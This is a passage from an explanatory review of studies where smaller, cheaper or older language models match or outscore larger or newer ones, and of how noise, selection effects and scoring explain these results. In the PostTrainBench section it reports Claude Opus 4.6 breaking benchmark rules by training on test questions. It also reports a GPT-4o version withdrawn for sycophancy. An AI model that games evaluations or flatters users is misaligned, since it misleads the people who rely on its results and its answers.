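| Multi-view Reasoning | BLINK | 4 | 22 | 30 | Yes |
| Jigsaw | BLINK | 3 | 16 | 36 | Yes |
| Forensic Detection | BLINK | 3 | 13 | 30 | No |
| Relative Reflectance | BLINK | 3 | 11 | 17 | No |
| Object Localization | BLINK | 3 | 10 | 22 | Yes |
| Scene | MME | 3 | 21 | 16 | Yes |
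| Autonomous Driving | MMT-Bench | 3 | 9 | 23 | Yes |
| Relation Reasoning | MMT-Bench | 3 | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| Emotion | MMT-Bench | 3 | 3 | 6 | No |
| Coarse Perception | MMBench | 3 | 8 | 21 | No |
| Organic Chemistry | MMMU | 3 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| Investment | MMMU | 3 | 5 | 13 | Yes |
| Thermodynamics | MMMU | 3 | 3 | 9 | No |

Some overlap between families would occur by chance. Reversals appeared on 76 of the 222 subtasks in InternVL3.5, 54 in Qwen3-VL, 21 in Gemma 3 and 20 in Molmo 2. If they fell on subtasks at random within each family, about four subtasks would show them in three or more families. The true chance figure is probably somewhat higher, because subtasks with more questions more easily reach a flip count of 5. The 13 subtasks observed still look like more than coincidence, so something about them seems to make reversals more likely.

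A small model can outscore a large one without having a skill that the large one lacks. Multi-view Reasoning, the only subtask that recurs in all four families, shows two frames from a video and asks whether the camera is moving left or right, so guessing scores about 50%. When Saxena and colleagues repeated some of their strongest cases, the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models each scored 51.9%, about the same as guessing, while the 32-billion model scored 24.1%. The 32-billion model was wrong about three times out of four, so it was probably picking up something about the motion but reporting the direction backwards.

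Molmo 2's result on the same subtask looks even less like a difference in skill. The 4-billion and 8-billion models disagreed on 131 of the 133 questions, and the smaller model was right on 73 of those and the larger on 58. Two models would produce that pattern if one nearly always answered "left" and the other nearly always answered "right". The higher score would then depend on which answer was correct more often.

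The Jigsaw reversals are more convincing, because the smaller models there scored about 80%, far above chance. They also persisted in repeat tests. Running the same prompts on different hardware changed the flip counts of six of the strongest cases by up to 11 in either direction, but their average stayed at 31.5. Reordering the answer options shrank some leads, in one case from 30 to 9, without overturning any. A change of 11 would eliminate many of the weaker reversals, though, since 183 of the 375 have a flip count between 5 and 7.

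Wrong answer keys could also explain some reversals. Three of the researchers checked 127 questions that only the smaller model had answered correctly. By majority vote, they judged that the larger model had made a real mistake on 84% of them, and that the rest were ambiguous or had wrong official answers. They had included extra questions that looked suspicious, so the share of real mistakes may be higher among all the questions that only the smaller model answered correctly.

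### Mixture-of-experts models and step-by-step prompts

In the Jigsaw example, the larger model is larger only in total parameters. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the dense 4-billion-parameter model that beat it. If all the reversals came from such pairs, the finding would be about mixture-of-experts models rather than size.

Mixture-of-experts models do not account for all the reversals. Excluding them leaves 25 of the 47 pairs and 193 reversals, a rate of 3.5%, which is almost the same as before. On Jigsaw, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model also beat the dense 32-billion-parameter one, by 44 to 11. Reversals were still less common when the larger model had at least twice the active parameters of the smaller one, occurring in 2.9% of those comparisons and 6.1% of the others.

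Saxena and colleagues also checked whether larger models were losing because they had to answer immediately. They reran both models in all 375 reversals with a prompt to think step by step. The median flip count fell from 8 to 0. The smaller model still led by at least five questions in 96 cases, while the larger model now led by at least five in 101. The larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost.

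About 42% of the reversals on BLINK and 49% of those on MME, another test of perception, remained under the new prompt, compared with 8% of those on MMMU, which uses university-level questions. This may be because written reasoning helps a model more with a chemistry problem than with recognizing what is in a picture, but Saxena and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Why these results do not isolate size

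Saxena and colleagues say they cannot attribute the differences they found among released models to parameter count alone. Models in one family can also differ in training data, post-training, active parameters and vision encoder, the component that turns an image into input for the language model. In 104 of the 375 reversals, the two models had different types of encoder. In the 46 reversals from Gemma 3 and Molmo 2, both models had the same type, so the encoder is a less likely cause there. Larger models may also have seen more of the benchmark questions in training. The researchers suggest training several sizes under one fully published recipe, which nobody had yet done for this purpose.

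Random variation in training is another source of doubt, and testing a single copy of each model cannot resolve it. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained 50 copies of each of five sizes of BERT, an early language model. Copies of the same size differed only in random details such as their starting weights and the order of the training data. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, two copies of the same size typically disagreed on about 8% of questions, even though their overall accuracy differed by only about 0.1 points. Each of the 19 vision-language models is a single copy, so if its developer trained it again, the results would probably change on some of the questions that it got wrong and a smaller model got right.

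With 50 copies per size, Zhong and colleagues could measure how often each size got a particular question right. To see how large a difference luck could produce, they also compared two mixed groups, each with equal numbers of small and large models, so any difference between these groups had to be noise. The largest size did worse than the smallest by at least 40 percentage points on 4.2% of questions, while the mixed groups differed by that much on only 0.3%. Subtracting the second percentage from the first leaves about 4% of questions on which the larger models really were worse, although they were 10 points better overall.

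All five sizes had the same training data and method, so comparing them gives much better evidence about parameter count than comparing released models. The results show that adding parameters can make a model get some questions wrong that a smaller one gets right, even as its average score rises. Part of the loss came from bad labels. Zhong and colleagues judged the official answer clearly correct for 66% of the most strongly reversed questions, compared with 86% of the others. They could find no pattern among the reversed questions that were correctly labelled. BERT is also very small by today's standards, so the 4% figure may not apply to current models.

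Their results also show how much a strict correction can miss. On the same data, the Benjamini–Hochberg method confirmed only 1.9% of questions as ones where the largest models were worse, less than half as many.

### Telling large models to be brief

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, MD Azizul Hakim proposes that large models can do worse than small ones because they write more than they need to and introduce errors as they go. Hakim tested 31 language models, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from GSM8K (school mathematics), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and three multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

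For each problem, Hakim compared the share of small models (up to 10 billion parameters) that answered correctly with the share of large models (at least 70 billion) that did. The small models led by more than five percentage points on 115 problems (7.7%), and the large models led by more than five on 715 (48.1%).

Hakim then gave the 115 reversed problems to three small models and four large ones under three prompts: the ordinary prompt, one asking for a brief answer, and one asking for the answer alone. The table gives the percentage correct.

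| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 40.2 | 44.2 |
| Brief answer | 81.3 | 66.5 | 14.8 |
| Answer only | 69.5 | 61.7 | 7.8 |

When the large models were asked to be brief, their median answer length fell from 197 tokens to 78 and their accuracy rose by 26 points. They overtook the small models on the GSM8K and MMLU-STEM problems. Hakim concludes that wordiness caused the errors and that large models are more capable than their results with ordinary prompts suggest.

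### What selection alone would produce

The experiment used the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them. Some of those failures were bad luck and unlikely to recur, so large models would probably have improved on these problems under any new prompt, even one that had nothing to do with length.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose four large models each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of one another. The chances that few of them succeed are:

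- None right: 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.2%
- One right: 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³ ≈ 2.6%
- Two right: 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² ≈ 15.4%

If four large models each have an independent 80% chance of answering any question correctly, at most two of them will be right on about 18% of questions. Small models that average 70% on every question will outscore them on all of those, even though the large models are more likely to be right on every question in the test. The large models average 46% on the questions they lost. If they answered those questions again, they would average about 80%, a gain of 34 points without any change in how much they write.

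Real models do worse than in this example on some questions and better on others, and they often make the same mistakes, so luck will not explain everything. But the number of large models in the example is realistic. Hakim's text mentions 11 models with at least 70 billion parameters, but the paper's list contains only four, all versions of Meta's Llama. With four models, one changed answer moves their average on a problem by 25 percentage points.

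Hakim had every model choose its most probable next token at each step, so repeating the same prompt should give the same answer. Chance still affects the results, because a slight change of wording can change which token a model chooses when two have similar probabilities. Wang found that the variation between one model's possible answers to a question usually matters more than which questions a test includes. When that variation is large, a small number of questions cannot give a reliable result.

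The experiment lacked two controls that would have helped separate the effect of brevity from the effect of selection. Both new prompts restricted length, so there was no placebo prompt that changed the wording without limiting the length. Hakim also ran the new prompts only on the 115 reversed problems, and not on problems that had not been selected for the large models' failures. It is therefore unclear whether brevity helps large models overall. A gain of 26 points on 115 problems is about 30 more correct answers. If the brief prompt lowered accuracy on the other 1,370 problems by 2.2 points, it would lose as many as it gained.

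The small models' results also fit a selection effect. These models had done unusually well on these problems, so new prompts should lower their scores, and both did. Scores fell only 3 points with the brief prompt but 15 with the answer-only prompt. The larger fall may be partly because the models had to do mathematics without writing out any working.

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena and colleagues also chose their 375 cases because the smaller model had led, so some of those leads would have shrunk under any new prompt. The 96 leads that survived the step-by-step prompts are better evidence than the 279 that did not.

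### Differences between the prompts

Hakim's prompts differed in more than length. For the multiple-choice tests, the ordinary prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:", while the brief prompt asked for a letter and one sentence of explanation. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it could not find a letter. A large model that discussed the right option at length without naming its letter would thus have failed under the ordinary prompt and passed under the brief one. Answers also stopped at 512 tokens, which could have cut off a long solution before its conclusion.

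Hakim checked 200 randomly chosen answers and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. Scoring errors are therefore rare overall, but they could still be common among the 115 problems, because a problem is more likely to be on that list if the program misread a large model's answer.

The pattern across the five benchmarks fits either explanation:

| Benchmark | Reversed problems | Small models' lead, ordinary prompt | Small models' lead, brief prompt |
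|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The brief prompt reduced the small models' lead most on ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA and MMLU-STEM, the three multiple-choice tests. The lead did not shrink on BoolQ, where the ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No". Hakim suggests that BoolQ needs longer reasoning because a model has to combine several sentences of a passage. A simpler explanation is that the brief prompt, which allowed ten words and asked for a reason, was no stricter than BoolQ's ordinary prompt. The two benchmarks on which large models overtook small ones had only 24 problems in total.

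The choice of models probably also exaggerated the effect. Hakim chose the four large models partly because they seemed especially prone to overthinking, and calls the two-thirds reduction in the gap an upper bound. Two of the four, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-67B, fall below the paper's own 70-billion-parameter threshold.

Long answers may still cause some of these failures. In Gema and colleagues' controlled tests, longer reasoning lowered accuracy on certain tasks. In Hakim's experiment, large models solved many of the problems they had previously failed, so those failures do not prove a lack of ability. However, the experiment does not establish how much of the 26-point gain came from writing less.

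### Formats that hold small models back

Test formats can also make small models look worse than they are. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrowed an idea from research on children, that a young child may have a skill but fail a test of it because the instructions are confusing. They tested 13 open-weight models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and no post-training, to see whether demanding formats lowered the scores of small models more than those of large ones.

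The researchers tested four skills, each in an easier and a harder format: completing patterns of digits, judging grammar, predicting the last word of a passage, and solving word problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the harder version of the digit puzzles, the model had to write out the missing digits. In the easier version, it only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than the other listed answers. In the harder grammar format, the model had to say which of two sentences was more correct, while in the easier one the researchers compared the probabilities it gave the two sentences.

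A model may choose the correct answer from a list but fail to write it when no list is given. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 0.20 to the correct answer, 0.10 to each listed wrong answer, and 0.30 to some irrelevant text. It picks the correct answer from the list but writes the irrelevant text when it answers freely. A larger model that assigns 0.60 to the correct answer gets the question right in both formats. The larger model therefore looks far better in the free format, although both models rank the correct answer above the wrong options.

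The harder format generally lowered scores, and lowered them more for smaller models. The relationship with size was statistically significant for digit puzzles, grammar and word prediction, but not for the word problems. But in the Pythia family, the harder format lowered scores by roughly the same amount at every size on both the digit puzzles and the word problems. On grammar, the Pythia and OLMo models scored near chance whenever they had to answer an explicit question, so a smaller drop for larger models could not show up.

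Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points during its training. Its ability to solve digit puzzles and predict words appeared earlier in the easier format than in the harder one. The model's size stayed fixed, so how much a harder format lowers performance depends on how much training a model has had as well as on its parameter count.

On the word problems, larger models did not generally score higher. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is the tempting answer. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers, much as in the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks where an easier problem resembles the real one. Smaller models slightly preferred the correct answer when they had only those two to choose from. When they wrote freely, they mostly gave neither answer and rarely solved the problem. A tester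 who used only the two-option format would miss this and could report that small models reason better.

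## Smaller products that match or beat larger ones

Most people who use a language model choose between a flagship product, a cheaper "mini" or "flash" version, and an open-weight model small enough to run on their own hardware. Four studies from 2026 report that the smaller product matched or beat the larger one on some practical tasks. The evidence is much stronger for some of these results than for others.

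### Cataloguing old dissertations

At the Bodleian Libraries, Arana-Catania and Jefferies gave five models page images of 87 dissertations, mostly from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and asked for complete catalogue records. Their 12 prompts combined three record formats, simple or advanced instructions, and either the title page alone or all the pages. A program compared each of the 5,220 records with the library's old catalogue card for the same dissertation.

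BLEU, one of the three measures, is based on how many short word sequences in the record also occur in the reference text. In MARC, a standard library format, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.746, the newer GPT-5 0.681 and GPT-4.1 0.530. GPT-4.1-nano, the cheapest version, also beat GPT-4.1, with 0.664. GPT-4.1-mini had a higher BLEU score than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with each of the 12 prompts, so its lead was not due to a lucky choice of prompt. Results on the other two measures were less clear. Across the nine combinations of format and measure, GPT-4.1-mini had the best average in six and GPT-5 in three. The paper gives no error bars, and all 12 prompts used the same 87 dissertations. GPT-4.1-mini's lead over GPT-4.1 looks reliable for this collection, but its lead over GPT-5 does not.

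The measures may also have given short records higher scores. Another measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words that the record and the card share by the number of different words in the two combined. Suppose a card has 12 different words. A record that repeats 10 of them and adds nothing scores 10/12, or 0.83. A record that repeats all 12 and adds 12 correct words about the subject and degree scores 12/24, or 0.50.

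GPT-4.1's scores fit this explanation. The advanced instructions asked for authoritative names and proper catalogue records, which the old cards would not contain. In the JSON format, those instructions cut GPT-4.1's average BLEU score from 0.41 to 0.16 and left GPT-4.1-mini's almost unchanged. On the 13 records that cataloguers had redone, GPT-4.1 led on all three measures, with an average BLEU score of 0.138 against 0.105 for GPT-4.1-mini. But not everything GPT-4.1 added was useful. In one record, it invented a height of 22 cm for a volume it had seen only in cropped images.

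GPT-4.1 produced the reference text by transcribing the cards and putting them into each format. If this biased the comparison, it should have favored GPT-4.1, so it can't explain why GPT-4.1 lost.

### Fifteen questions about code

*RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15 questions that programmers had raised while reviewing each other's code. Each model answered every question three times, and three researchers graded the answers against detailed rubrics. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B scored 63.63% and gpt-oss-120B 59.54%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 64.30% and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.01%.

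Both gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts. The larger has nearly six times as many total parameters as the smaller, but their active parameters differ much less (about 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion).

A gap of 4.1 points on 15 questions equals about 60% of the marks for one question. If the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, the average difference would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. Asking each question three times reduces the effect of randomness in the answers, but it does not make the 15 questions more representative of programmers' questions in general.

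The paper's significance tests support this reading. Grok 4 came first with 69.29%, but it was significantly better than only the seven lowest-ranked models. It was not significantly better than gpt-oss-20B, which scored 5.7 points lower. The smaller gap between the two gpt-oss models could therefore easily be noise, and the 0.3-point gap between the Gemini models is no evidence of a difference.

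The marking scheme may have contributed too, since it deducts more for false statements than for omissions. It deducted 15.7 percentage points from gpt-oss-120B for false statements, one of the three largest such deductions among the 20 models.

Repeated runs can change a ranking even when the questions stay the same. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of models as tools for medical assessment, cites a re-evaluation of leading models in which 83% of single-run leaderboards ranked at least one pair of models differently from the majority of three runs. The chance that any particular pair is in the wrong order is much lower, because a leaderboard contains many pairs.

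### Agents that diagnose faults

Companies that run AI agents on their own equipment are often limited to models of about 8 billion parameters. To find out how much this limit reduces quality, Wang and Woisetschläger (2026), in *Agentic Performance at the Edge*, tested open-weight models from the Qwen, Phi and Mistral families on 60 tasks. The agent had to find which service had caused a jump in cloud-computing costs in 25 of the tasks, and the root cause of a fault in a computer system in the other 35. Each agent had at most 12 steps, and the researchers ran every model three times.

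Scores did not rise steadily with size in any of the three families. Alibaba's Qwen Coder models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all scored 33.9%, the highest result in the study. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.45 seconds per task and the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 6.22 seconds, so the smaller one was the better choice for this work.

The three models may differ in capability despite the tie. A score of 33.9% is about 20 tasks out of 60, with a standard error of about 6 points, so the largest model could have a real advantage of several points that did not appear in this test. The fault-finding tasks could hardly separate the models because the best scores were roughly 6 to 10%, or two to four tasks out of 35.

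Models of the same size sometimes differed more than models of different sizes. At 7 billion parameters, the Qwen model trained for coding did much better than the general-purpose one, but at 3 billion, the coding model did no better or slightly worse. Results also varied by generation. Phi 3.5 scored close to zero, while the later Phi-4 Mini, also with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 28.6%.

Some of this variation probably reflects how well each model could use the tools. Wang and Woisetschläger used the same prompts and tools for every model. About 90% of the Qwen models' failures were wrong answers, but more than half of the Phi models' failures on the cost tasks involved tool errors, often combined with running out of steps.

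### Predicting the next step in a procedure

*David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) trained models to predict the next step in business procedures, such as handling a travel permit or a payment request. It used seven sets of real records, ranging from 1,791 to 156,072 cases, and kept about a fifth of each for testing. It adapted four GPT-2 models, with 39 million to 774 million parameters, and three Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. Within each family, scores were very similar at every size, and a shortage of test items cannot explain this result.

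They also tested a simple counting rule, which uses only the current step and predicts whatever followed it most often in the training records. The language models clearly beat this rule on only two of the seven sets.

Size may have made little difference because there was little more to learn. If approval follows a submitted claim 80% of the time, for example, always predicting approval is right 80% of the time, and a larger model can do better only if the earlier steps contain clues about the other 20%. One set with 324 kinds of activity had the opposite problem, and all the models did poorly on it.

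The task also made little use of what the models had learned about language, because Weytjens and Weber replaced the layers that handle words with new ones for the activities in each set of records. Small transformers trained from scratch often did better than the adapted language models. This result is therefore weak evidence about how the same language models perform on ordinary text.

Even this comparison changes more than size. OpenAI trained three of the GPT-2 models on the same text, but another developer trained the smallest on only part of that text. Weytjens and Weber also trained the largest GPT-2 model with one tenth of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) they used for the smaller ones.

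### Where the larger product leads

In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the more expensive Claude models clearly outperform the cheaper ones. An AI agent receives a small base model, a benchmark and ten hours on one powerful graphics processor, and has to train the model to do better on that benchmark. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 23.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across three runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic's cheaper mid-range tier, scored 16.4% in a single run. In the previous generation, Opus 4.5 averaged 17.1% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9%. This gap is about the same size but less certain, because Opus 4.5's score had a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Opus also did substantially better than Haiku, the cheapest tier.

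Sonnet 4.6 nevertheless led by a wide margin on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The models it trained averaged 42.4%, compared with 24.7% for those trained by Opus 4.6. Cheating by Opus 4.6 probably explains much of this reversal. When a run broke the rules, for example by training on test questions, Rank and colleagues replaced its score with the untrained model's score. They flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's runs, including eight of its 12 runs on HumanEval. If those eight each received the average untrained score of 12.8%, the other four must have averaged about 48%, which is above Sonnet's average.

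The software around a model can matter more than its tier. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own agent software and 7.7% in an open-source alternative. That 12-point difference is larger than the gap between Opus and Sonnet, so running the larger model in unsuitable software could easily make the smaller one look better. Both Claude tiers ran in Anthropic's own software, which makes their comparison fairer.

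Broader measures also usually favour the larger tier, though not by much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores Opus 4.5 at 149.9 (range 146.6 to 152.6) and Sonnet 4.5 at 146.4 (range 143.1 to 148.9) on an index that combines many benchmarks. When the cheaper model is also the newer one, the order can change. In another Epoch AI dataset, Sonnet 4.5 scores 146.9 and the older Opus 4.1 scores 144.3, but the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, and the difference in release dates could explain the gap.

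More recent products show the same order. On HANDBOOK.md, a test of whether agents follow company policies, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 52.3%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 47.7%, and Claude Fable 5.1, from another of Anthropic's lines, at 47.1%. Distinguishing the 0.6-point gap between Sonnet and Fable from chance would require tens of thousands of independent tasks.

### What the reversals have in common

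The table puts the smaller or cheaper product first in each pair. The last column lists other known or likely differences that could have affected the result.

| Task | Models | Scores | Test items | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataloguing, against old cards (BLEU, MARC format) | GPT-4.1-mini / GPT-4.1 | 0.746 / 0.530 | 87 dissertations | Perhaps training; sizes undisclosed |
| Cataloguing, against old cards (BLEU, MARC format) | GPT-4.1-mini / GPT-5 | 0.746 / 0.681 | 87 dissertations | Release date, probably training; sizes undisclosed |
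| Cataloguing, against fuller records (BLEU, MARC format) | GPT-4.1-mini / GPT-4.1 | 0.105 / 0.138 | 13 dissertations | Perhaps training; sizes undisclosed |
| Questions about code | gpt-oss-20B / gpt-oss-120B | 63.63% / 59.54% | 15 questions, three answers each | Perhaps training |
| Questions about code | Gemini 2.5 Flash / Pro | 64.30% / 64.01% | 15 questions, three answers each | Perhaps training; sizes undisclosed |
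| Diagnosing costs and faults | Qwen Coder 7B / 14B / 32B | 33.9% each | 60 tasks, three runs | Perhaps training |
| Predicting the next step | GPT-2, 39M to 774M; Qwen-3, 0.6B to 4B | No consistent gain from size | Seven sets of records | Learning rate; training text of the smallest GPT-2 |
| Training small models | Sonnet 4.6 / Opus 4.6 | 16.4% / 23.2% | 28 combinations | Number of runs, perhaps training; sizes undisclosed |
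| Training small models, HumanEval only | Sonnet 4.6 / Opus 4.6 | 42.4% / 24.7% | Four base models | Penalties for cheating, number of runs |

All the reversals and ties come from narrow tasks, but they share no other feature. The gaps on the code questions are small enough to be noise. GPT-4.1-mini's lead over GPT-4.1 is large but depends on the reference records. Most models had little room to improve on a counting rule when predicting the next step, and the fault-finding tasks were too hard for nearly all the models. The HumanEval reversal probably comes from a penalty for breaking the rules.

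These studies cannot show how often smaller products beat larger ones. Researchers are more likely to highlight a surprising result than an expected one, and a study that compares 20 models has many pairs in which the smaller model could beat the larger one by chance.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

Whether a larger model counts as better can depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), an influential paper in *Nature*, examined this in ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the research project BigScience. These models were released between 2020 and 2023, so the results are now historical.

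The tests covered 3,142 additions, 1,570 anagrams, 2,341 questions about cities, about 1,500 science questions and 730 tasks such as reformatting data. The researchers gave the models each item in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers, which they sorted into correct, wrong and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, excuses and text that did not answer the question.

An ordinary accuracy score treats wrong and avoidant answers alike. These invented results for 100 questions show what it can hide:

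| | Correct | Avoidant | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Large model | 55 | 10 | 35 |

The large model gives 25 more correct answers and 15 more wrong ones. Of the 70 questions the small model doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer to 20 (29%). The large model gives a wrong answer to 35 of its 45 (78%). If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one point, the large model scores 20 and the small model scores 10. If a wrong answer loses two points, the large model scores −15 and the small model scores −10. The small model scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 25/15, or about 1.7 points.

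Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Larger models gave more correct answers, but among models without further training to follow instructions, the larger ones also gave considerably more wrong answers. The number of avoidant answers fell. Training to follow instructions had a similar effect. LLaMA and BLOOM allowed a fairly well-controlled test, because nine of their models had versions with and without this training after identical pretraining. The instruction-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers.

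In the title, "less reliable" refers to whether users can predict or catch a model's mistakes, not to how accurate the model is. Even the best models failed on some easy questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on the harder ones. In a separate study, people often accepted wrong answers as correct.

Models without instruction training often produced text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so the small models' avoidance was not necessarily caution. Some of the increase in wrong answers therefore came from larger models learning to answer at all. The tests also left out models that use elaborate reasoning or external tools.

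The RubberDuckBench results show a similar trade-off in newer models. OpenAI's o3 scored 64.93%, one of the highest results, but made false statements on 10 of the 15 questions. Meta's Llama 3.3 made them on only 7 but scored lower, mostly because it left out relevant information. A heavier penalty for false statements would have narrowed the gap and might have put Llama 3.3 ahead.

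## Older versions that beat newer ones

New versions usually score higher than the ones they replace. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, it reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record, scoring about five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which it replaced.

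A benchmark's record score can't fall when a new version does worse than its predecessor, and an index that merges many benchmarks can rise while scores on some of them drop. To find these regressions, researchers have to give both versions the same task.

### The prime-number test

The best-known case comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the models had to judge whether a number such as 17,077 is prime, with instructions to think step by step before answering yes or no. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought the result to a wide audience.

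Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. A model's score could therefore depend entirely on which answer it favoured, as on the Modus Tollens task in the Inverse Scaling Prize. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their default answers had changed.

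Chen and colleagues later revised the study to include 500 composite numbers. The table gives the percentage correct, worked out from their published counts.

| Version | Primes | Composites | All numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6 | 70.4 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4 | 99.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8 | 84.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8 | 65.6 | 76.2 |

The June version of GPT-4 said "composite" nearly every time, so it did about as well as chance. But the March version got 70% of the composites right, which doesn't fit the claim that it called almost everything prime. The results probably differ because the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, so that a model could not use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about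 67% of those are even or end in 5. A model that recognised only these and called everything else prime would score 67% on the composites and 100% on the primes, close to what the March version scored. This suggests that GPT-4 had a modest skill in March that it no longer showed in June.

The June version of GPT-4 had mostly stopped following the instruction to think step by step, so its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4. That instruction had raised the March version's score from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the June version scored 51% with or without it. The same thing happened when Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers a range contained. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its average reply shrank from 2,164 characters to 10.

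On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's replies that ran without editing and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The prompt had asked for code only, but the June version added formatting marks that display code neatly in a chat window and make it invalid as a program. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the original study had not checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4's score rose from 52% to 70% between the two versions. The June version wrote correct programs more often, but software that ran its replies unedited would have failed far more often.

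### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do when prompted suitably, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argue that chatbots acquire their capabilities in pretraining, which takes months for the largest models and is too expensive to repeat. Fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, is much cheaper, and developers do it regularly. An updated model should therefore keep roughly the same capabilities, but its behaviour may change a great deal. In slides from October 2023, they summed up the GPT-4 case by saying that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability.

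The argument is weaker for today's models. Li's comparison of wrong answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 suggests that consecutive versions can come from separate training runs. A new version may therefore really lack something the old one had. Developers now also use large amounts of reinforcement learning after pretraining to teach models to reason, which may change more than their behaviour.

When a newer model scores worse than an older one, a tester can check whether it still has the capability by rewording the prompt, allowing more reasoning or cleaning up the output before scoring it. If the score recovers, the model still has the capability. If none of these changes restores the score, a real loss becomes more likely, though a better prompt might still exist.

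A change in behaviour can still break a user's software, and it can be serious enough to make a developer go back to the older version. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company then trained GPT-5 specifically to avoid this. On a test where lower scores are better, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o.

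### More answers, more errors

OpenAI (2025) reported a clearer regression in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report published with those models. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 gave false answers about twice as often as the older o1. The table gives percentages for PersonQA and for SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions.

| Model | PersonQA, correct | PersonQA, hallucinated | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, hallucinated |
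|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 47 | 44 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 49 | 51 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 20 | 79 |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less world knowledge. It explained o3's result by saying that the model "tends to make more claims overall", some right and some wrong, but added that it needed more research to understand the cause.

The figures fit this account. If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% of PersonQA unanswered and o3 only 8%. By answering more questions, o3 raised its share of correct answers by 12 percentage points over o1's, and its share of false answers by 17. When it answered, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 75% for o1. If a correct answer adds one point to a model's score, o3 scores higher only if a false one subtracts less than 12/17 of a point, or about 0.7. Users might reasonably prefer o3 if they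 can easily check answers and o1 if they can't.

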